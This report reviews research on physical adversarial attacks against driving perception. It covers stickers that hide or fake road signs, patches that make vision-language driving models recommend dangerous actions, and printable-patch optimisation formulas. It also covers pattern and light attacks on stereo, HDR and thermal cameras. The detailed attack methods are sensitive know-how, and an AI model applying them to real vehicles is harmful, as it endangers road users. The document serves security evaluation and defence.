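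The 2023 result also does not cover every driving function. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites it as a central reason for closed-loop tests on real hardware, but also describes earlier work in which patches on the road surface pushed a lane-centring system out of its lane before a driver could react. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on automated vehicles, notes that a tracking error leads to a crash or hard braking only if the affected object is close to the car and interacting with it.

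### Four commercial cars on a car-park roof

The 2023 attacks were white-box, and the car existed only in software. Wang and colleagues later tested production cars. They borrowed or rented four of these five models: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson, all from model years 2023 or 2024. They didn't disclose which model they left out or which result came from which car.

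One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. The researchers tried the three methods from the 2023 study on each pair, computing every pattern once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, another published detector, which gives the 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

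An attack succeeded if the display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. Only two combinations worked, each in all three runs, and both targeted the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both stop and speed-limit signs. No attack worked against the same car's speed-limit function.

The transfer rates reported in the original papers were a poor guide to which attacks would work on the four cars. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, but failed against all four. RP2 had reported only 18.9%, yet one of its patterns succeeded against one commercial car in all three attempts. The overall success rate of 6.67% therefore understates how vulnerable that car is to that pattern.

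The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is too high because it counts all sales of the five brands on the list, although the team tested only one model each from four of them, and a manufacturer may use different systems in different models.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

During the tests, the researchers noticed that some cars kept signs in memory for much longer than a typical tracker, which drops them within about three seconds. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and took the sign away. They waited for 20, 40 or 60 seconds and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present every time, even after 60 seconds.

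The researchers call this spatial memorisation. The car stores the sign's type and location, and clears the entry when it passes that location, however long that takes. This makes sense for a driver, because a new speed limit applies from the sign onwards.

If a car remembers the signs it recognises, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise and store it. Planting a false sign takes only one success, because the car then keeps the sign in memory.

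Suppose the car gets n chances to recognise the sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability p. Then

chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.9 and n = 20, hiding works in about 12% of approaches, while faking is practically certain to work. Even a poor fake, with p = 0.1, would work in 88%. This simplified calculation treats the chances as independent and equally difficult, and a single recognition as enough to store a sign.

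Wang and colleagues' own measures allow for success rates that change with distance. They divide the approach, of length d, into n bands. Let hᵢ be the share of frames in band i in which the attack hides the real sign, and aᵢ the share in which it makes a false one appear. The car travels at speed v and needs at least a time t to store a sign. Then

SysHA = ∏ hᵢ^(d/(nvt))

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − aᵢ)^(d/(nvt))

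SysHA is the estimated success rate of a hiding attack, SysAA is that of an appearing attack, and ∏ multiplies the terms for all the bands. The car travels a distance vt in the time it needs to store a sign, so it has d/(vt) chances to store one over the whole approach. The exponent is the number of those chances in each band.

For example, RP2's pattern hid the sign from YOLOv2 in 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% of frames in the six bands from 0 to 30 metres, an ordinary average of 56.8%. At 30 mph, with one second needed to store a sign, SysHA is only about 15%, because the weak bands lower the product. If half a second is enough, it falls to about 2%. The true time couldn't be measured, because the shortest display lasted one second and the cars needed no longer than that. Averaging over times from 0.05 seconds to one second and over three common speeds gave a SysHA of 6.6%.

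Attacks computed on one research model and tried on six others succeeded in 39.1% of frames on average, but their average SysHA was 12.6%. This is closer to the 6.67% on the roof, though the two numbers come from different tests and needn't match.

The new measures can also reverse a ranking. The SIB method has one version that hides stop signs and another that fakes them. The hiding version did better frame by frame, but after allowing for memory, it scored 45.1% in white-box tests, while the faking version scored 87.6%. When the patterns had to transfer to other models, the scores were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for faking. A refinement to another faking attack raised its frame-by-frame rate by more than 20% but added almost nothing under the new measure, because the simpler attack already scored 98.2%.

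However, spatial memorisation can't fully explain why the attacks failed on the roof, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the one car that the patterns fooled has it. The commercial detectors may differ too much from the research models, or their makers may have tuned them differently for different signs.

The slow driving probably helped the cars too. By the researchers' formula, a car that needs one second to store a sign gets about 13 chances to do so over 30 metres at 5 mph, but only about two at 30 mph. A pattern that works in 90% of frames throughout the approach would hide the sign in 24% of slow approaches and 79% of fast ones. The 6.67% result comes from a car driving slowly on a roof, so the same stickers might work more often at street speeds.

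The success of false signs against commercial cars fits this account. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reports an attack that made these cars display false signs in 97% of runs. It also reports a closed-loop test in CARLA of whether a false stop sign would make the car stop. The new pattern stopped the car in all ten runs, while three older fakes never did because the car recognised them too late to react. In outdoor footage, one of the older fakes worked only from about 15 metres, compared with 30 for the new one. A single recognition may be enough to put a false sign on a dashboard, but a false sign can stop a car only if the car recognises it early enough to react.

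### Driving models without a separate tracker

All these results concern cars that detect objects first and decide what to do in later steps. Many newer research systems are end-to-end, meaning that a trained model turns sensor data into a path or driving commands, often without a separate tracker that requires several detections in a row. If the tracker is what keeps an error in one frame from affecting how the car drives, these systems could be easier to attack.

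The CARLA tests by Sahu and colleagues give some support to this worry. They drove two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, along a busy 1,130-metre route and disturbed either every camera frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame. The table gives Transfuser's driving score, which was 100 without an attack.

| Disturbance | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|
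| Blur, as from a sound attack | 0.1 | 18 | 36 |
| Ghost objects, weaker | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60 |
| Ghost objects, stronger | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60 |
| Coloured stripes, low severity | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60 |
| Coloured stripes, medium severity | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 |
| Coloured stripes, high severity | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 |

The last column matters most here. Transfuser lost between 40 and 78 points when every eleventh frame was bad, which is roughly two bad frames a second at 20 frames a second. A tracker with Apollo's settings would keep a known object through a one-frame gap and wouldn't accept a ghost object that appeared for only one frame.

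But the results in the table are erratic. Stripes in every fourth frame did not lower the score at medium or high severity, while stripes in every eleventh frame lowered it by 78 points. Each score seems to come from a single run, because each penalty is an exact product of the fixed factors for individual mistakes. For example, a car scores 60 if it finishes the route but collides with one other vehicle, which may be bad luck in heavy simulated traffic. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to dismiss as luck, but it would take many more runs to tell whether occasional bad frames are dangerous.

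Interfuser, which includes a safety controller that restricts the driving commands, usually lost fewer points under attack. With blur in every eleventh frame it scored 70, compared with 74.2 undisturbed. Its undisturbed score was low because it drove slowly, stopped unnecessarily and ran out of time. In some attacked runs it scored the maximum of 100, which also shows how much the results vary. The controller did not help against continuous blur, which reduced Interfuser's score to 1.5.

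An experiment with simulated pedestrians suggests the opposite. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put the picture on the pedestrians' T-shirts. They targeted SimLingo, which uses a language model to interpret the camera image and turns the result into driving commands. They chose it from 27 driving programs because it was the only one that reliably stopped at stop signs and drove on when there was none. CARLA's scoring penalises a missed stop sign only lightly, so the other programs may have learned to give stop signs less weight.

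One pedestrian with the full pattern never stopped the car in ten runs, whether standing or walking. SimLingo did report a stop sign more often with a standing pedestrian, about 18 times per run compared with 10 for a plain T-shirt. In another test, two pedestrians each wore half of the pattern, and the halves lined up from the camera's position to form a larger image. The car never stopped in ten runs when the pair stood still, but it stopped in five out of ten when they walked along the pavement at about its speed and stayed in view.

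The researchers conclude that false signals have to persist to affect the car. That seems right, but the experiment is better evidence for the effect of walking than for the effect of the computed pattern. A walking pair wearing the computed pattern stopped the car in five of ten runs, compared with three of ten for a pair with the ordinary flower and one of ten for a pair in plain T-shirts. Five against three is no evidence of a difference (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.65), and even five against one could be chance (p = 0.14). The flower is also red and roughly the shape of a stop sign, and SimLingo falsely detected about six stop signs per run at this junction even with no sign and no pedestrians there.

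A car can have some protection from brief errors even without a tracker. SimLingo makes a new decision many times a second, and the car's mass keeps its speed from changing much between decisions. One false "stop sign" slows the car slightly, and the next correct decision brings it back up to speed. Short errors therefore average out, provided that none causes a violent movement and nothing is close by.

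Some attacks produce longer errors. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, placed computed patterns on a bus shelter and a billboard in CARLA to test three vision-language driving models. With the patterns in view, the models recommended the attacker's chosen action, such as accelerating towards a crossing pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76% of frames. Without them, the models gave unsuitable advice in about 4% to 6% of frames. The errors lasted for 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row on average. The frames were half a second apart, so a typical run of errors would last three to four seconds. Most trackers don't retain data for that long, so simple smoothing over time wouldn't remove the errors. These figures cover only the models' recommendations, so they don't show how often the car would have hit the pedestrian.

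An end-to-end model also gives a white-box attacker a more direct target. With SysAdv, the attacker had to work out which detection errors would survive the tracker and the planner. In *Off the Rails* (2026), the attacker computes a pattern from the planned path, either to push the car forward regardless of the traffic or to make it brake abruptly. Because this attacks the planner directly, the attacker doesn't have to predict whether a detection error will change the plan.

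Such attacks are hard to score fairly because a simulated car never drives the same route in quite the same way twice. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the attacked car strays from a reference path and subtracts how far the undisturbed car strayed at the same moment. An attack succeeds only if this excess, averaged over several consecutive steps, is above a threshold. The short window keeps a single bad moment from counting as a success, without hiding a serious error in the average for the whole drive. By this measure, attacks on NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models changed the car's path in up to 72% of drives. These attacks garbled the models' text instructions and didn't alter the camera input, so the result is little evidence about printed patterns, but the measure would suit those too.

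Removing the tracker probably changes which attacks the car resists more than it removes protection altogether. A car that remembers signs is hard to blind to a real sign but easy to deceive with a false one. A car that reacts only to what it sees now should be harder to deceive with a brief false sign, as SimLingo was, but it may also forget a real sign that disappears from view just before the junction. None of these studies tested this directly by running the same attack on the same driving program with its memory switched on and then off.

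## Does a patch that works on screen work when printed?

A pattern usually gets weaker when it is printed and captured by a camera. The simulated drives in the 2023 stop-sign study used footage of real printed signs, so the results already included any loss from printing, but most computed attacks have no such footage.

Researchers disagree about how much weaker patches are when printed. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put printed patches on and around real cars and reduced a detector's confidence by 25% to 85%. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test and called their patches "entirely ineffective".

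### From the file to the photograph

Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. The median colour was off by 14.4 units on a scale where people can barely notice a difference of 1, and the printed colours were 46% less vivid on average.

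An expensive printer doesn't prevent patches from changing when they are printed and photographed. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) used a printer that costs about $35,000, but 99.34% of the pixels in the photographed patches still differed from the digital versions. That figure overstates the problem because it counts even the smallest change. When the researchers photographed an unchanged scene twice, 30 seconds apart, 78% of the pixels differed because of camera noise and small changes in the surroundings. The largest change in any one pixel is more informative, averaging 221 brightness levels out of 255 for the printed patches and 75 for the unchanged scene.

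Distance removes fine detail. As Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, neighbouring colours blend when a patch shrinks in the picture. Shrestha and colleagues calculate how many cells of the pattern fall within the width of one image pixel:

ρ = R · g / s

R is the number of cells across the patch, s is its width in metres, and g is the width of ground that one pixel covers. If a 2-metre decal is 256 cells across and each camera pixel covers 5.6 cm, ρ is about 7.2. Each pixel averages a block about seven cells wide, so any effect that depended on single cells is lost.

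A patch looks narrower from an angle, and at 60° from head-on it appears half as wide. Light changes its colours and can add glare, and movement blurs it. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, geometry mattered more than light. They tested a decal on SegFormer-B0, a model that labels every pixel of an image. The decal's success rate was 17.4% in the morning and 10.8% in the evening. With the camera almost directly overhead, the rate fell from 69.1% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres.

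### Three ways to prepare a patch for printing

Expectation over transformation (EOT) optimises a patch over many sampled views instead of one. At each step, the software changes the patch at random, for example by rotating, shrinking or dimming it, and pastes it into a picture. It then adjusts the patch to reduce the average loss:

minimise E[ L(x, t(P)) ]

P is the patch, x is a picture, t is a random set of changes, and L is a number that falls as the attack gets closer to succeeding. E is the average over many pictures and sets of changes.

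Attackers often add two penalties to the loss. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, minimise

max(S) + 0.01 · NPS(P) + 2.5 · TV(P)

S stands for the detector's confidence scores, so the first term pushes down the highest one. The non-printability score (NPS) grows as the patch's colours move away from a reference set of printable colours. Total variation (TV) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. In the version that Bagley and colleagues use, with pᵢ,ⱼ as the value of the pixel in column i and row j, it is

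TV(P) = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

A plain sheet has a total variation (TV) of zero, and random noise has a high one. Keeping a patch's TV low produces larger, smoother areas of colour, which survive printing and distance better.

EOT prepares a patch only for the changes the attacker sampled. A patch that must work in many pictures is also weaker in each one. Shrestha and colleagues first computed a separate patch for each of 24 pictures, using only printable colours, and all 24 succeeded. A single decal designed to work across many vehicles and heights succeeded in 41.7% of the same pictures.

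Sampling more conditions may not help either. Woo and Lee got mixed results when they added simulated fog, rain and snow to the sampled views, though they concluded that this didn't improve the patches. A roof patch trained without weather reduced the detector's confidence by 72.59%, compared with 53.76% for one trained with it. But the patch trained with weather reduced mean average precision more, from 56.22% to 4.10%, compared with 5.98% for the patch trained without it.

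NPS can keep a patch away from colours that no printer could produce, but it can't correct for light, angle or distance. Its reference colours are also usually generic, while real output depends on the printer and paper. Some researchers therefore measure how colours look once printed. *TRAP* (2026), which attacks AI models that control robots, describes printing a colour board, photographing it and training a small network to predict how each digital colour will look to the camera.

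Restricting a patch to measured colours doesn't always weaken it. Shrestha and colleagues compared such a patch with one that used evenly spaced digital colours. The measured colours worked better against three of six conventional pixel-labelling models, but worse against a model that finds objects from a text prompt and against two of four detectors. In their tests, neither paler colours nor a smaller palette explained the gains.

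How much a total variation (TV) penalty helps depends on its weight. Woo and Lee's patches reduced confidence by 33% with no TV penalty, 81% with a weight of 1, and 47% with a weight of 40, which smoothed the patch to almost a single colour. These tests were on screen, so the penalty's benefit isn't limited to printing. It probably also helps because the software shrinks the patch to fit a small car.

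### From 0.66 on screen to 0.90 in print

Biton and colleagues measured how much weaker patches become when printed. They computed patches for a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant, and tested them on two detectors with a camera half a metre away. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch. It fell to 0.66 when the patches were pasted in digitally and to 0.90 when they were printed as stickers, so the printed patches had less than a quarter of the digital effect.

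The effect varied widely between objects. With YOLOv3, the cup's score fell from 0.97 without a patch to 0.24 with the digital patch and 0.58 with the printed one. The plant's score fell from 0.81 to 0.25 with the digital patch but rose to 0.87 with the printed one, so the printed patch made the plant slightly easier to detect. If a detector reported only objects scoring above 0.5, the digital patches would have hidden the object in two of the ten combinations of object and detector, and the printed patches in none.

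The test was small, and its attacks came from a public software library at default settings. An attacker who had measured the printer's colours might have lost less of the patch's effectiveness in printing. Instead of printing the patch, the researchers propose projecting it onto the object, photographing it, adjusting it and repeating, so that each adjustment accounts for the real light and camera. This requires a stationary object with a suitable surface, preferably a pale one.

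### Mapping where a patch works with AdvScene

A photograph shows a patch from only one position. APRICOT, a benchmark from 2020, contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in everyday scenes. REAP, another benchmark, uses software to insert patches into real driving pictures, matching the perspective and lighting. Neither lets a tester move the camera freely around a patch in a real place.

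Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, built a method that does:

1. They photograph a real scene from many sides, without a patch, and reconstruct it with 3D Gaussian splatting. This technique represents the scene as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints.
2. They choose one view, called the anchor view, and compute a patch for it with an existing attack method.
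3. They embed the patch in the reconstruction by recolouring blobs on the object's surface and adding new ones for fine detail.
4. They draw the scene from many other viewpoints and run the model under attack on each picture. The patch stays fixed.

Embedding the patch is the hard part because only the anchor view shows what it should look like. Many 3D arrangements would reproduce that view, including a patch that floats in front of the object. The software therefore fits a plane to the object's front surface and keeps the new blobs close to it. It also penalises changes outside the patch in the other views.

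The result is the patch's operational envelope, the set of views from which the attack succeeds:

E = { θ ∈ Θ : S(θ) = 1 }

Here θ describes the camera's position, direction and lens settings, Θ is the full range of conditions tested, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails.

To check the method, Yuan and Zhang printed patches and attached them to objects in seven scenes: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They took about 300 pictures of each scene. For each physical test photograph, they estimated the camera's position, rendered the same view with AdvScene, and made a simpler version by pasting a warped patch into a picture of the clean scene. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

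| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
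| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

Yuan and Zhang define agreement as 100% minus the difference between the simulated and real success rates. Overall agreement is 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for pasting. These figures make both methods look more accurate than they are, because overestimates in some rows cancel underestimates in others. A weighted coin that came up "success" 45% of the time would also score above 99%. The plain average of the agreement in each of the eight rows is a better guide, at 93.7% for AdvScene and 81.0% for pasting.

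Pasting a patch into a picture is least accurate in close, slanted views, where a tester who relied on it would report a serious weakness that doesn't exist. A real patch almost never worked in those views, but the pasted one succeeded in about 60% of pictures because it kept too much of its head-on appearance.

Beyond 3 metres, however, AdvScene overestimated success by 15 to 17 percentage points, and pasting came closer to the real rates. This is a problem for road signs, which a car must recognise from much farther away. Yuan and Zhang attribute the errors to the target's small size in the picture and limit their main conclusions to near and medium distances.

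They then applied AdvScene to 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes from Waymo's public data, without printing patches for any of them. Success was usually highest near the anchor view and fell as the camera moved away. In the driving scenes, the envelope was lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. The same patch could have different envelopes on different detectors. For each scene, the researchers produced 2,457 views by varying nine camera settings one at a time. This shows how far each setting can change on its own before the patch fails, but a patch that works at a longer distance and at a steeper angle separately may still fail when the two are combined.

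AdvScene also helped show which preparations matter. Patches made without EOT barely worked outside the anchor view, and strong EOT widened the envelope considerably. Most of the gain came from sampling geometric changes such as perspective and size, while sampling only blur or camera noise barely helped. NPS hardly changed the envelope, but nothing was printed in this comparison, so it couldn't have shown NPS's main benefit.

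The method covers flat patches in mostly static scenes. It leaves out changing light, weather, motion blur and printing flaws, and it tests single models rather than whole driving systems.

### Three staged tests from above

Hiding vehicles from drones and aircraft is a hard test for a printed patch, because the camera is far away and the target is small. Du and colleagues filmed cars from the height of a ten-storey building, about 40 metres, and from a drone at about 60 metres. Hartnett and colleagues filmed a Jeep in the Californian desert, mostly from about 120 metres, in strong sun and dust. They had used EOT, but their detectors were trained on images unlike the desert footage, and they judged some of the results by eye. The greater distance may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies, though the patches and detectors also differed.

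Woo and Lee (2026) report that patches transfer well to print. But they credit their table of physical results to Du and colleagues, and the two studies' video frame counts match exactly, so this appears to be the same 2021 evidence. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports high success with printed patches, on vehicles and people seen from the ground. It shows example photographs but gives no success rate for the printed patches, so readers can't tell how much effectiveness the patches lost when printed.

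Woo and Lee also compare places to put the patch. On screen, strips on the ground around a car reduced confidence by 85.51%, more than a roof patch did. When printed, the roof patch worked better, leaving two parked cars in sunlight with 25% and 29% of their usual score, compared with 43% and 75% for the strips. The strips also have to be placed carefully, while a roof patch moves with the car. The ranking depends on the measure too, because even on screen the roof patch reduced mean average precision more than the strips did.

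Shrestha and colleagues printed their decal at a small scale, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without it. A 1:50 model photographed from one-fiftieth of the distance fills as many pixels as the real vehicle, but its paint and gloss don't scale the same way. Of 24 pairs of photographs, 21 matched the heights in the simulation. The detector found the vehicle in both photographs of all 21 pairs.

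Zero successes in 21 attempts doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

The simulated rate was 0.121, which is below that bound. If the printed decal worked as often as the simulated one, 21 failures in a row would happen about 7% of the time. The test therefore couldn't establish a gap between simulation and reality.

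Even this bound is probably too low, because it treats the 21 pairs as independent when they came from only seven camera poses. If all the pictures from a pose succeed or fail together, there are only seven independent attempts and the bound rises to about 0.35. The one success in the session came from a photograph taken closer up, outside the simulated range. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that a conclusive test would need about 100 pairs.

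### Why a patch test needs a control patch

A detector may miss a car because of the computed pattern or because something is covering the roof. To tell the two apart, testers need a control patch, an object of the same size without the computed pattern. Shrestha and colleagues used the ordinary cargo marking they had based their decal on as the control. The table gives simulated success rates for the decal in measured printer colours.

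| Model | Computed decal | Control decal | Control as a share of the attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS (detector) | 5.3% | 4.9% | 92% |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | 4.1% | 3.7% | 90% |
| RetinaNet (detector) | 5.1% | 3.4% | 67% |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 2.9% | 1.1% | 38% |
| CLIPSeg, prompt "a car" | 43.3% | 32.6% | 75% |
| DeepLabv3-R101 (pixel labelling) | 76.8% | 17.3% | 23% |
| SegFormer-B0 (pixel labelling) | 12.7% | 0.1% | 1% |

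For three of the four detectors, most of the patch's apparent success came from covering the roof. The computed pattern mattered much more for the conventional pixel-labelling models.

The choice of control can change the conclusion, though. A plain grey square of the same size made SegFormer-B0 miss 8.2% of vehicles, compared with 0.1% for the cargo marking. With the square as the control, simply covering the roof would account for nearly two thirds of the decal's 12.7% miss rate. A careful test would therefore include several controls, such as a plain sheet, random noise and an ordinary design.

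Woo and Lee tested random patches on screen. On the roof, a random patch cut mean average precision from 56.22% to 20.01%, and the computed one cut it to 5.98%. The random patch alone therefore accounts for about 70% of the fall, which seems to contradict their conclusion that the computed patterns caused most of the damage. The printed tests compared patched cars only with unpatched ones. AdvScene likewise subtracts the model's failures in the same view without a patch, which allows for difficult views but not for the effect of covering the object.

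A test with controls also needs more photographs. A tester would need about 2,200 independent photographs of each decal to have an 80% chance of distinguishing RetinaNet's 5.1% from the control's 3.4%. Few teams could reprint, reposition and photograph patches on that scale.

Bagley and colleagues made fair comparisons more cheaply by placing a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures and switching between computed patches, a black screen and random noise without moving anything. They repeated this at distances of 2 to 9 metres and at angles of up to 45° to either side. The computed patches generally weakened with distance, but some results jumped sharply from one position to the next, so a test at a single distance could easily mislead. Because the patches were shown on a screen, the effect of ink would need a separate test. The researchers also tried the patches on detectors they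 hadn't used to design them, and found the physical results too weak to report. If other teams also leave out such failures, published patches will look more reliable than they are.

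## Which sensor attacks do simulators fail to show?

A simulator can only expose weaknesses in what it models. Testing a printed patch mainly requires a realistic picture of the patch. Other attacks exploit the way a sensor turns light into data, and a simulator that leaves out the relevant step of that process won't show them, however many scenes the tester runs.

### From light to the AI model's input

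In a camera, light passes through a protective window and a lens, and the sensor collects it for a set time, called the exposure. Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them to keep both bright and dark areas visible. Software then corrects known flaws in the lens and sensor (calibration) and adjusts the contrast. A stereo camera also compares the pictures from two lenses and calculates an object's distance from how much it shifts between them.

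A lidar fires a laser pulse and times the echo. If the round trip takes a time t and c is the speed of light, then

distance = c · t / 2

Driving simulators reproduce some of these steps and leave out others. The table compares real sensors with the standard ones in CARLA.

| Step | Real sensor | CARLA's standard sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Window and lens | Bend, scatter and reflect light | Approximate distortion and flare, with no window |
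| Exposure | Collects light over a period of time | Set the brightness of one rendered picture |
| Merging | Combines pictures taken at slightly different moments | No equivalent |
| Calibration | Corrects flaws and may leave small errors | Start with identical pixels and exact camera positions |
| Stereo depth | Matches two pictures | Read the distance from the 3D scene |
| Heat | A thermal camera measures infrared radiation | No thermal camera |
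| Lidar | Times the echo of each pulse | Draw a line to the first surface, with optional random noise |

Testers can add the missing steps themselves, for example by placing two virtual cameras side by side and running ordinary stereo software on the images. But this takes work, and few testers will do it unless they already suspect that the step is vulnerable to attack.

### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

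A stereo camera calculates distance as

Z = f · B / d

Z is the distance, f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the lenses, and d is the object's shift between the two pictures. With f = 1,000 pixels and B = 12 cm, a car 10 metres away shifts by 12 pixels.

Suppose the back of the car shows stripes that repeat every 6 pixels. The software looks for the same stripe in both pictures, but several stripes match. If it picks a neighbouring stripe, d becomes 6 and the car seems to be 20 metres away, or d becomes 18 and the car seems to be 6.7 metres away. The same 6-pixel error can therefore make the car seem 10 metres farther away than it is, but only 3.3 metres closer.

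Engineers have long known that repeating patterns confuse stereo matching. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, showed that an attacker can finely control the error. They traced the weakness to how the camera samples the pattern in pixels and how it is calibrated, which both influence the match the software chooses. On a ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera, their patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. They also tested an Intel RealSense camera, two standard matching algorithms, three deep-learning models and a model that combines stereo with lidar. The deep-learning models had a similar weakness, so switching to one doesn't remove the problem.

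The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, making part of it seem closer than it was. Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. Cars in the stop-sign tests often coped with brief errors, but an emergency brake has to act on brief evidence to be useful.

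After making the initial finding with real cameras, the researchers used CARLA to show that the attack is feasible at up to 40 km/h. CARLA's standard depth camera could not have produced the initial finding, because it returns the correct distance whether or not there is a pattern.

The reported braking happened because an obstacle seemed closer than it was. An obstacle that seems 20 metres farther away than it is could be more dangerous, because the car might brake too late.

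An earlier attack, *DoubleStar* (2021), created phantom obstacles by aiming a strong light at each of the two lenses, so the software matched the two bright spots as one nearby object. The newer attack needs only a pattern on a real obstacle. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, warns that regularly spaced objects such as fence slats can cause the same error without an attacker. Existing defences failed against the newer attack, so the team wrote software that detects when several matches look almost equally good and suppresses the false depth.

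### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Merging exposures works well only if the light stays steady while the camera takes them. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke this assumption with a pulsed light in *Lights, Camera, Attack*. A long exposure usually catches more of the pulses than a short one, so the pictures don't match and the merged result can be too dark, too bright or low in contrast.

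They first simulated the attack in Blender, a 3D graphics program, including the merging step. With the light 4 metres away at night, their darkening score rose steadily from 15% for a 2-watt source to 80% for a 20-watt one. In daylight, the picture changed by less than 4%.

Tests on real cameras confirmed only some of the simulation's results. The effect did weaken with distance, poor aim and brighter surroundings. But in the dark, an iPhone 16 Pro and a Raspberry Pi camera usually produced brighter pictures instead of darker ones, and a stronger light didn't always have more effect. With other cameras, part of the picture darkened or lost contrast. Manufacturers merge exposures in their own ways and rarely publish the details, so one simulated merging routine can't represent them all.

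Merging can't explain everything either. A camera that took single exposures also darkened severely in 27% to 30% of frames, depending on the comparison.

The most dramatic results came from a Wyze security camera, and the pulsed light may not explain them. Under that light, 33.7% of frames were at least 80% darker than under a steady light that was equally bright at the camera. But the steady light had raised the picture's median brightness from 11.2 to 68.2, so an ordinary frame of the unlit room would also count as 80% darker. The camera also switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten trials with the pulsed light and in none of the 20 with steady or irregular light. Neither control was an unlit room, where the camera might switch on its lamp anyway.

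The researchers also tested a parked car running OpenPilot, with the light 3 metres in front of the camera. The display stopped showing the green planned path and the red warning that the path was blocked. They didn't observe the driving software's internal decisions, so the test doesn't show how a moving car would respond.

The proposed defence compares the exposures before merging them and discards one that doesn't match the others. It caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 test cases, but those cases were simulated and the corruption was always in the longest exposure. A real light may corrupt a different exposure or several at once.

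### Heat and thermal cameras

Some cars carry thermal cameras to detect people at night or in fog. In surveillance, attackers have hidden from such cameras by changing the heat pattern of their clothes. Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, in *The Heat is On*, instead attacked the camera's own processing with a heat lamp whose radiation people can't see. They found weaknesses at three steps:

- **Lens:** Heat reflects inside the lens and creates a second image on the opposite side of the picture. The round opening of a thermal camera preserves the shape of the source, so a person-shaped source can produce a person-shaped ghost.
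- **Calibration:** Every few minutes, the camera estimates the error of each pixel and corrects for it. If a hot object is in view at that moment, the camera corrects too much in that area. After the object has gone, a false shape remains until the next calibration.
- **Contrast:** The camera fits the scene's temperatures into a limited range of brightness. A very hot object takes up most of the range, and a pedestrian fades into the background.

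The contrast weakness appears when the camera's contrast adjustment becomes linear, as it often does in scenes with widely varying temperatures. The researchers' measurements then fit the formula

brightness = 0.83 · 255 · (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min)

I is the pedestrian's raw reading, and I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest readings in the picture. If the lowest reading is 0, the pedestrian's is 100 and the highest is 120, the pedestrian's brightness is about 176 out of 255. Adding a lamp with a reading of 1,000 anywhere in the picture reduces that brightness to about 21.

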